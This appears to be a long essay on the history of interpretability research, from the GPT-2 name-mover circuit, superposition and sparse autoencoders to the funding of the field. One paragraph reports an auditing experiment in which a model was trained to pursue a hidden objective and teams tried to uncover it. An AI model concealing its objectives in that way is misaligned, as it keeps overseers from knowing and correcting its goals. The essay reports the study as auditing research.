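Olah also said in the interview that interpretability is unusual in not requiring researchers to train models. One organization can train a model, and many people can then study it. If he was right, outsiders needed access to model weights much more than they needed a supercomputer, and OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2.

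### A circuit in the smallest GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., November 2022) showed how much a group could do without a frontier model. Its five authors, all at Redwood Research, studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The model's weights take up about half a gigabyte and had been public since February 2019.

The team studied how the model completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. A simple procedure solves the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

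They measured success by the difference between the final scores of the two names:

logit difference = score(Mary) − score(John)

The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences with varying names, places and objects. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

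The team worked backwards from the answer using a method they called path patching. They paired each sentence with a version containing three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They then ran the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output from the other version, only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen target. Ordinary activation patching lets a change spread through every later head, so it can't distinguish a head that acts on the target directly from one that acts through other heads.

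With the final scores as the target, patching any of three late heads greatly reduced the logit difference. All three attended mainly to "Mary" and copied it. The next target was whatever made these heads choose "Mary", which led to four earlier heads, and one more step back led to the heads that notice the repetition. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Where its heads attend in the example | What they do |
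|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Send the same signal without the detour through "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | From the last word to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
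| Name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Some of the heads behaved unexpectedly. Induction heads predicted the next word in Anthropic's two-layer models, but here their output mainly points to the position of the first "John". The negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and the team guessed that they keep the model from being too confident. When the team removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because the backup heads started doing the same job.

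To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. The circuit alone produced a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's 3.56, a measure they called faithfulness.

They also used the circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it more likely to err. They split the example into two sentences and inserted "Mary had a good day" between them. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent normally. An extra "John" in the middle sentence didn't cause this problem. The team acknowledged that somebody could have found these examples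 without knowing about the circuit.

### How complete the circuit is

Faithfulness is a weak test when a model has spare parts. Suppose it contains two separate circuits that both do the task, and either one is enough. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect score and miss half of the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked whether the circuit C and the full model M still behave alike after losing the same set of heads K:

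incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. For a complete circuit, the gap should be small whatever K is. There are too many possible sets to test them all. The gap was small when the team chose K at random or removed whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole preference for the right name. Something outside the circuit could produce much of this preference, and the team did not identify it.

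A comparison in the same paper makes the 87 percent look less impressive. A simpler circuit, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the full circuit missed by 0.46, so the less complete explanation scored better. The team also left every MLP layer in place. Removing every MLP layer after the first makes the model unable to do the task, so the circuit depends on components that nobody had explained.

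Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, questioned this score by repeating the test with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by removing entire heads. When Miller and colleagues cut only the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did. Other reasonable choices gave lower scores. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not in many individual cases. Some of the most extreme scores probably come from dividing by a very small number, which happens when the full model rates the two names almost equally likely, but this does not explain the wide spread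 in the middle of the range.

Researchers still have no agreed way to test whether a circuit is complete or faithful. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) tests completeness by deleting the circuit from the model and checking whether the rest can still do the task, because testing only a sample of the possible sets of components can mislead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that path patching can show that a set of heads is enough for a task, but not that it includes every head that contributes. According to *MIB* (2025), a proposed benchmark for the field, researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc.

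Access to a larger model would not have solved any of these problems. Miller and colleagues found the weaknesses using the same public weights, and a model with more heads has more sets to check.

The delay of nearly four years between the release of GPT-2 small and this study therefore needs another explanation. Part of it is that the methods came later. Path patching extends the mediation analysis of 2020, and Wang and colleagues took their notation and their test for induction heads from Anthropic's papers of 2021 and 2022. Anthropic had demonstrated these borrowed ideas on small models, which weakens the argument that access still mattered indirectly because the company had large ones.

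Outsiders had also not fully studied the models already available to them. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small number of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of these did not attend to either name. They left further analysis for later work. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had been public for more than a year by then, yet the most detailed account of a circuit in a language model covered the smallest GPT-2 model.

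### Results that needed a frontier model

Miller and colleagues list seven studies, published between 2020 and 2023, that used patching or similar methods on language models. The list includes studies by Vig's and Wang's groups, one of a circuit that completes Python documentation, and one of how GPT-2 small determines that one year is later than another. All seven studies used models that anyone can download.

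Anthropic's 2022 study of induction heads, which relied on copies of models saved throughout training, is a better example of inside access producing a result sooner. Stanford researchers had released similar copies of models the size of GPT-2 small and medium in 2021, so outsiders could have seen the bump in the training curve at that scale. They had no such copies of models close in size to Anthropic's largest until EleutherAI released its Pythia series in 2023. Access probably made the work on larger models possible about a year sooner, but the study's evidence was weakest for those models.

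Some results are about a particular closed model, and only its owner can produce them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, and found that it picks a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Anthropic's work with sparse autoencoders on its commercial models also required inside access. Both came well after 2022, once the methods were ready for models of that size. Olah's argument is more persuasive for this later period than for 2021, when nobody could yet explain the MLP layers of even a small model.

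Outsiders have far more to work with now than they did before 2022. Public models with hundreds of billions of parameters have been available since 2022, and in August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of a language model with about 117 billion parameters, its first since GPT-2. The remaining difficulty is running such models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, say that experiments on large models need costly hardware and engineering that is impractical for most researchers. Their solution, which resembles a public Garcon, is a shared service that hosts the model and runs the experiments researchers send to it.

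In 2026, the leading companies still do not publish the weights of their most capable models, so outsiders depend on them to study anything that only those models can do. Many researchers choose small models anyway. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the sentences about John and Mary, partly because there was so much earlier work to compare with, and looked in the activations for signs that the model would get the answer wrong.

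## Superposition and the delay before sparse autoencoders

The Anthropic team had full access to large models and good in-house software in 2021, but still could not explain most MLP neurons. They suspected superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. If they were right, the directions that matter in a network are mixtures of neurons. Researchers now search for these directions with sparse autoencoders, which first gave convincing results on language models in 2023. But a group with one gaming GPU had found similar directions in BERT by March 2021, using an older method.

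### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that its activations are points on a plane, and the network has three features to store. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. The network can instead use three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

It stores the features by multiplying each direction by its feature's strength and adding the results, which gives a single point h. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

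If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The first is right and the other two should be zero. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both errors.

If the first two features are active together, each gets 1 from itself and −0.5 from the other, so the three readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU sets the third reading to zero, which is correct, but the other two are half what they should be. If all three features are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

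So the scheme works only when features are rarely active together, and we can work out how rarely. Assume that each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability p, independently of the others. The total squared error is 0 when at most one feature is on, 0.5 when two are on and 3 when all three are. On average:

error with shared space = 0.5 · 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and not store the third. The network then minimizes its error on the third feature by always outputting that feature's average value, which gives an error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal when p is one third, and sharing gives the smaller error only when p is lower. For features that are on 1 percent of the time, the error from sharing is about 65 times smaller.

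With more dimensions, the potential gain is much larger. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Text also contains a great many rare features. For example, language models contain information about people with little public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

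All of this mathematics already existed. Compressed sensing, the study of recovering a mostly zero list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries, was an established field by the mid-2000s. Neuroscientists had an even older method, sparse coding, for finding the directions. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had applied it to vision in 1997.

### Sparse codes for words

Before BERT, NLP researchers gave each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. The individual numbers in these vectors had no obvious meaning. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, rewrote each vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large shared dictionary D. Leaving out a small penalty on the dictionary itself, they looked for the dictionary and the coefficients a that minimize:

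‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the vector. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of that push. Vectors of 300 numbers became lists of 3,000 coefficients, of which 91 percent were zero.

To test whether the new dimensions meant anything, the team showed people five words, four of which ranked high on the same dimension, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The participants were right 57 percent of the time with the original dimensions and 71 percent with the sparse ones. But the main purpose was to make better inputs for other programs, and the new vectors raised scores on a set of standard tests by an average of 4.2 points.

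Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, came even closer to the later idea, and also used the word "superposition". They proposed that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing) + α₂ v(drawn match) + …

They derived this from a simple model of how text is generated, in which the weight of a sense is the share of the word's occurrences with that sense. To check it, they merged pairs of unrelated words into single artificial words and predicted the resulting vectors. With 1,000 pairs, the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, the average fell to 0.77.

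Sparse coding then recovered the senses of real words, using about 2,000 shared directions that the team called discourse atoms. Sharing makes this possible because one vector on its own can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. A clothing direction that also helps to rebuild the vectors for "shoe" and "jacket" is a good candidate for one sense of "tie".

By 2016, researchers had a theory of superposition for word vectors, a method for undoing it and some evidence that people could interpret the result. Nobody had yet applied this work to the inside of a network that processes whole sentences.

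### A dictionary for BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, did so in March 2021. They took the twelve-layer version of BERT, which represents each token with 768 numbers, and left its weights unchanged. Because of the residual stream, they expected features to persist from layer to layer and trained one dictionary for all of them:

x = Φα + ε, with every coefficient in α at least zero

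Here x is the vector for a token at some layer, Φ is the dictionary, and ε is a small error. In each training round, the program searched in 1,000 small steps for the best sparse coefficients for a batch of 200 vectors, then adjusted the dictionary slightly. Training took 200,000 rounds, or roughly two days on an Nvidia 1080 Ti.

The team first looked at BERT's 768 dimensions individually and found no clear meanings. The directions in the dictionary, which they called transformer factors, were much easier to interpret. One factor responded to the word "left" in any sense at the input, but by layer 4 the examples that activated it most strongly were all about somebody leaving. A simple classifier using only this factor's activation could tell whether "left" was a verb about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech (their F1 scores, which account for both false positives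 and missed cases, were 96.5 and 96.3).

Other factors responded to patterns that researchers were unlikely to probe for. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion, as in "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of the 200 examples that most activated it at layer 6 had this form, but 95.5 percent did at layer 10. Another responded to strings of adjectives, and the team tested it on sentences they wrote. Its activation was 9.5 for the original sentence, 9.2 with other positive adjectives, 8.2 with negative ones and 0 for an unrelated sentence that also contained a quotation mark.

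Perhaps the most interesting factor was one that Yun and colleagues labeled a "repetitive pattern detector". It responded to passages that repeated a phrase, whatever the phrase was. They inferred that BERT was detecting almost identical vectors regardless of their content, and suggested studying how attention makes this possible. This detection is close to the matching step of an induction head, which Anthropic described nine months later.

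The evidence was limited. It came mostly from the strongest activations, as in Geva's study of MLP neurons. The team chose the labels itself, and some look doubtful. The examples for a factor called "Male name", for instance, include a mushroom and a dinosaur. The team also did not test whether changing a factor inside the running model changed the output, or measure how much of its performance BERT keeps when the dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations. Without such tests, a skeptic could argue that the factors are patterns in BERT's activations that BERT does not use.

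### Why few people took it up

Yun and colleagues presented the dictionary as a visualization tool to supplement probes. That was reasonable for an audience of NLP researchers, but few of them were trying to trace computations through the weights, so most had no particular need for better units of analysis than neurons.

The researchers who needed sparse autoencoders had been thinking about superposition for at least a year. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues hoped somebody might "unfold" a network so that each neuron had a single meaning. They pointed readers to methods from research on disentangled representations, which mostly tries to train models whose dimensions are already separate.

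The two groups had met. Before the essay came out, Olah had presented its ideas at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience, where Olshausen worked, and the essay's acknowledgements name Olshausen. A year later, Olshausen co-wrote the BERT paper with three others. So an inventor of sparse coding knew about the circuits work and helped apply his method to a transformer, but the method still did not pass from one group to the other. A lack of contact is therefore a less convincing explanation than it might seem.

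In October 2021, seven months after the BERT paper, Olah devoted a section of his research prompt for Bergal and Beckstead's call to polysemantic neurons. He used a hypothetical audit to explain why they matter. An auditor will see a bias if a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, but if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, nobody can say what the connection does. Olah asked whether researchers could unfold a network, or train one with fewer such neurons, but did not mention sparse coding or dictionary learning.

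Even in September 2022, the review of earlier research in *Toy Models of Superposition* covered disentanglement, compressed sensing and neuroscience but not the dictionary for BERT. The paper did by then identify the search for feature directions as "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem".

### The toy model

Anthropic's first published attempt at the problem, in June 2022, tried to prevent superposition. *Softmax Linear Units* replaced the usual activation function in MLP layers with one that lets a few strong activations in a layer suppress the rest. People who did not know which model a neuron came from could quickly find an explanation for 60 percent of neurons in the modified models, compared with 35 percent in ordinary ones. But the change hurt performance until the team added another normalization step. They suspected that this step let the models keep storing other features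 in superposition, using small activations that were now harder to see.

Three months later, *Toy Models of Superposition* showed in very small networks that superposition happens and when. Elhage and colleagues generated lists of features x, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and rebuild it:

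h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The worked example above is this network with three features, two dimensions and b = 0. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature i weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss is then roughly:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum falls when the network represents a feature, and the second rises whenever two directions are not perpendicular. In this linear case, the rise in the second sum from an extra feature always cancels out the fall in the first. With the ReLU, a negative dot product adds nothing to the second sum if only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the negative reading to zero, as it did with the two readings of −0.5. Training therefore tends to produce directions that point away from each other.

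With five features and two dimensions, the network's solution depended on how rare the features were. When they were always active, it represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the members of a pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. The changes between solutions were abrupt, which suggested to the team that superposition is a state a network can be in or out of, and so might be possible to eliminate. *Emergent phases of superposition*, a 2026 study of the same network with equally important features, also describes an intermediate state, called partial, in which some features overlap while others are still missing.

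Networks can also compute with features in superposition. The team trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were very rare, every neuron responded to several of them. In less extreme cases, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron seems to respond to only one feature if you check just its strongest activations, as researchers had also seen in real models.

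Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition itself probably occurs in real networks, but that some of the neat geometry might exist only in the toy model. In a real network, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. They asked whether there could be a statistical test for superposition, and devising one has remained hard. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a quantity from the toy model as the baseline for its own measure of superposition. That quantity was never meant as a general measure, but no other measure based on the weights was available for comparison.

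These experiments required almost no resources, so more money or a larger model would not have made any difference. The networks are tiny, the data is synthetic, and much of the work runs in a public notebook. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the results from an early draft, and the two at OpenAI found them "surprisingly easy to replicate". According to the contribution statement, Olah suggested the toy model and Elhage ran the first experiments. Someone with a laptop could have run them in 2016, when Arora's group was already writing about superposition in word vectors.

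### Sparse autoencoders

*Toy Models of Superposition* considers three ways to deal with superposition: building models without it, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combining the two. Elhage and colleagues were not very confident in the second. For a very large model, they expected to need a table of activations covering millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer. They called this "a major engineering challenge", and said the most important practical question seemed to be how to control whether superposition occurs.

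The second approach turned out to be easier than they feared. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They created artificial activations from known features and trained a small network to rebuild them. In the form that later became common, a sparse autoencoder computes:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

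x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The input x is an activation, f is a much longer list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. The loss has the same two parts as in 2015, a reconstruction error and a penalty on the total strength of the features. The main difference from the method used on BERT is that one matrix multiplication computes f, whereas the older method had to search for each vector's coefficients.

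The three-feature example shows why this can work. If features are rarely active together, nearly all the points on the plane lie on three lines from the center, 120 degrees apart. If an autoencoder aligns one direction with each line, it can rebuild any of these points with one feature. Any other three directions would need more features to rebuild some of the points, or would leave a larger error.

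The autoencoder recovered the true features of the artificial data. Sharkey and his co-authors wrote that this was contrary to some initial expectations and that they were sharing the result quickly so others could start using it. Their first attempts on a small language model were inconclusive.

Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors, including Sharkey, got the method to work on real models in September 2023, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They used two small public models from the Pythia series, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In an automated test, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature and tried to predict the feature's activations from that explanation. The features scored better than neurons or directions from several other methods. On the sentences about John and Mary, the team could also identify what determined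 the answer more precisely with these features than with earlier ways of dividing up the activations.

A month later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a much more detailed study of a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and about 131,000 features on 8 billion activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096. Its features included ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text, and human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones, so it was unclear how many features was the right number, or whether there is one.

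In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three dictionaries were trained on activations from a single point halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any token, and they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many features affected the model's behavior. For example, when the team raised the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, the model produced replies in which it identified itself as the bridge.

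Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. The team found features for only about 60 percent of London boroughs, although Claude could name them all. About 65 percent of the 34 million features never activated. OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 was also incomplete. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions reduced its performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

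### What filled the years after March 2021

*Toy Models of Superposition* came out 18 months after the dictionary for BERT, and *Towards Monosemanticity* came out 13 months later, making the total gap two years and seven months.

A lack of computing power explains very little of the delay. Yun's group trained on at most 40 million vectors, and Anthropic's one-layer study used 200 times as many. If the computation had grown in proportion, a university with 20 of the gaming cards Yun's group used could have done the larger training run in about three weeks, and autoencoders need less computation per vector than the older method. Computing power became a real constraint only when researchers moved to large models. Training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 public collection of more than 400 autoencoders, took more than 20 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

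The theory seems to have mattered more, though mostly as motivation. Yun's group did not need the toy model to train its dictionary, and the earlier work on word senses had already explained why such a dictionary might exist. But Sharkey and his co-authors said they started because of Anthropic's results, and their report came out only three months later. Apparently some people were able and willing to do this work as soon as they had a convincing reason.

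There is fairly direct evidence that researchers also lacked confidence in sparse autoencoders. In the October 2021 prompt and again in September 2022, the people most concerned about superposition put much of their hope in training models differently. *Towards Monosemanticity* recounts that the team changed its mind after constructing counterexamples that persuaded them sparser architectures would not prevent polysemantic neurons. They also found that standard dictionary learning had serious problems with overfitting, while a simple autoencoder trained on a very large amount of data did better than they had expected. Nobody could have learned this from theory, so progress depended on how soon someone tried it.

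Very few people were in a position to do this work. The BERT paper has four authors, the interim report three and the first successful paper on Pythia five. If two or three people interested in circuits had applied Yun's method to the MLP layers of GPT-2 small in the spring of 2021, they could probably have reached something like the 2023 results by the middle of 2022. They might also have run into the same overfitting, concluded that the method didn't work and set the idea back. The Pythia paper came nine months after the interim report, even though the people involved already knew that the method worked on artificial data, which suggests that getting it to work on a real model wasn't trivial.

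The shortage of people and the lack of confidence are hard to separate, because a field with more people can spare some of them to try methods that its leaders doubt. Both explanations fit the record much better than a shortage of computing power or model access does.

### Probes, random networks and the value of the method

The results of 2025 and 2026 suggest that an extra year or two of sparse autoencoders would have helped less than it would have seemed in the summer of 2024, when many researchers would have expected a great deal from it.

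In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request absent from the training data. If autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, a detector built from their features should work well on new types of request. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on these, and detectors built from autoencoder features did clearly worse. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team had produced Gemma Scope less than a year earlier and had reason to hope for a better result, but it decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

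Other studies had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of detector on more than 100 datasets. They found no consistent advantage for autoencoders, even in conditions that should favor them, such as very few examples or wrong labels. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark for steering models towards a given concept, found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the tested methods that change activations. Among those methods, autoencoders were not competitive with simpler ones.

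Other results cast doubt on whether the features belong to the model at all. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the features scored about as well on an automated interpretability test as those from trained models. So some of what makes a feature look meaningful must come from the text or the test. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points, and in one large case the two shared only about 30 percent of their features. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that autoencoders with partly random, frozen components did almost as well as fully trained ones on several common measures.

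The random-weights result is less damaging than it sounds, because the features of untrained models were mostly simple, such as responses to individual tokens, and the automated scores do not reward complexity. A random network also cannot produce a feature that changes what a model says it is. The disagreement between two autoencoders is harder to dismiss. It fits the view that a model's activations can be usefully divided in many ways, and it counts against the hope of a complete list of features that an auditor could check one by one. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave that hope as a main reason for solving superposition.

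Peng and colleagues made the most direct reply to the DeepMind results in June 2025, in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labeled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels. The comparisons with probes all start from a known concept, so they leave out the autoencoder's main advantage, which is finding concepts nobody has specified. The DeepMind team partly agreed, having found autoencoders useful for noticing unexpected flaws in a dataset.

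An Anthropic experiment from March 2025 gives this reply some support. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that succeeded all had access to the model's weights and training data, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools they used. But they also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the experiment does not show that autoencoders were necessary.

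If this reply is right, people in 2021 could have used an earlier autoencoder much as Yun's group used its dictionary, to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. This would have been especially useful for MLP layers, which the 2021 framework did not help explain. An earlier autoencoder might also have led sooner to attribution graphs, which trace a computation through features from a related kind of dictionary. It would probably not have produced a better detector for harmful requests, since linear probes were already available in 2018. Even the gain for MLP layers would have been modest if ordinary MLP neurons are nearly as interpretable as an autoencoder's features, as the 2025 comparison with key-value memories concluded.

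## Money and staff before 2022

Two or three more people applying the BERT dictionary method to GPT-2 in 2021 would have needed salaries and a few graphics cards, and it isn't obvious who would have paid for them. Most of the people who could work out a model's algorithms from its weights worked for companies, first Google and OpenAI and then Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was probably the largest charitable funder of AI safety research, asked for proposals for this kind of work in October 2021 and made its awards in April 2022.

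### What the companies spent

Olah spent four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, before moving to OpenAI. He has no degree. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2012 he took a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship, which encourages young people to go straight into research or business instead of university. A university would have found it hard to give him a research group on the usual terms, so the field may have needed a corporate employer to get started.

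OpenAI's Clarity team had five members in 2020. Its budget isn't public, but salaries probably made up most of it, since InceptionV1 is small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card.

Anthropic's finances are better documented. Co-founder Daniela Amodei said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) that seven people had moved over together from OpenAI at the beginning of 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least eleven former OpenAI employees by June, and Olah put the whole staff at 17 in his interview that year.

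Anthropic (2021) announced the $124 million in May. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round. The other investors included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Olah said the company had raised the money from individuals, not venture capital firms.

Very little of this can have gone specifically to interpretability. Olah said that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster, which all its research used. Dario Amodei described the large models as almost part of the infrastructure for safety research, like the cluster or the office. The framework for transformers came mainly from four people. If each cost the company $500,000 a year, which is a guess, the direct cost was about $2 million, or less than 2 percent of the round.

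The $124 million was therefore not the price of the 2021 results. The Amodeis said the move from OpenAI came from wanting an organization wholly devoted to one bet, on large models and safety together. That reason has little to do with how much OpenAI spent on interpretability. The results later helped to bring in money. When Anthropic announced that it had raised another $580 million in 2022, it listed the mathematical reverse engineering of small language models among its achievements.

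Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in general support in 2017, and some of it may have paid for the Clarity team's interpretability work. Academic researchers relied on their universities and ordinary research grants. The mediation, logit lens and dictionary work showed that people could make considerable progress without a special fund.

### The 2021 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's call was for projects on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intended even when the systems are more capable than the designers. Interpretability was one of four research directions, along with measuring risks, improving human feedback and making models truthful.

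The terms were fairly generous for a small project. Anyone, including people without an institution, could apply for up to $1 million over at most two years. The main part of the application was a two-to-five-page description, due on January 10, 2022, and the foundation planned to make final decisions by late March. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months. The foundation would not renew a grant, but it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for a larger one.

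Olah wrote the interpretability section, a research prompt that Bergal and Beckstead published on October 29. He wanted projects that map a network's parameters to algorithms and work on standard, widely used networks. He also asked for methods that can discover algorithms nobody anticipated, without assuming beforehand what the network computes. Read strictly, this last requirement rules out most probes and even the causal abstraction method of Geiger and colleagues, which tests an already proposed algorithm.

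Olah's section suggests that a funder could fairly easily have kept an earlier grant from going to probes and saliency maps by having someone from the Clarity team write the criteria. Olah could probably have written similar criteria two years earlier. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, already distinguishes Olah's aim of turning a network into understandable code from work that only approximates what a network does in particular cases.

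The awards came in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) put the total at $14,459,002 and named six recipients for interpretability work. Four were academics: Ruth Fong at Princeton, Roger Grosse at Toronto, David Bau at Northeastern and Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia. The other two were Kevin Wang and Monte MacDiarmid.

A later version of Open Philanthropy's announcement gives a total of $15,700,072 and notes that the amount was updated in March 2024. Its interpretability list adds Surya Ganguli of Stanford and omits MacDiarmid and Wang. All four people removed from the full list had appeared without an institution, so the foundation may have stopped naming individuals. It did not say how much each person received. If interpretability's share of the money matched its share of the recipients, it received about $3.5 million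 by either version.

The foundation made its awards about six months after the call opened. The time from award to results is harder to measure, because the academics were already working on related problems. Bau's group and its collaborators published *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* in October 2022, six months after the award. But it extended their *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which had appeared in February, before the awards, and had used activation patching to look for where a model stores facts. A Kevin Wang was also the first author of the November 2022 study of the sentences about John and Mary, though Open Philanthropy's list has too little detail to confirm that he was its grantee. At best, a funder could expect papers about a year after opening a call, and most of those first papers would come from researchers who had begun related work before the award.

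### Why there was no earlier call

Olah's section cited the Circuits thread as its evidence that people can reverse engineer modern networks. *Zoom In* came out in March 2020, so a funder who needed public evidence could have issued much the same call for proposals about 19 months sooner. Funding could have started in 2018 or 2019 if a funder had been willing to rely on private conversations with Olah.

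Skepticism at the time helps explain why nobody did. Hubinger wrote in a post that Olah saw his belief that very strong interpretability was possible at all as one of the biggest differences between him and many others in AI safety. Olah commented that the post described his views pretty accurately. Dario Amodei, who had worked with Olah at Google and OpenAI, later wrote that the conventional wisdom for decades had been that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. He acknowledged that what he saw at those companies colors his account.

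Some doubters asked for a demonstration. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the site, suggested testing whether anyone could turn a toy network of perhaps 100 neurons into understandable code. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team replied that they were working through this on a fairly sophisticated vision model and making progress. A larger team might have done both, but a toy network would have convinced few people, because the question was whether the approach worked on real networks.

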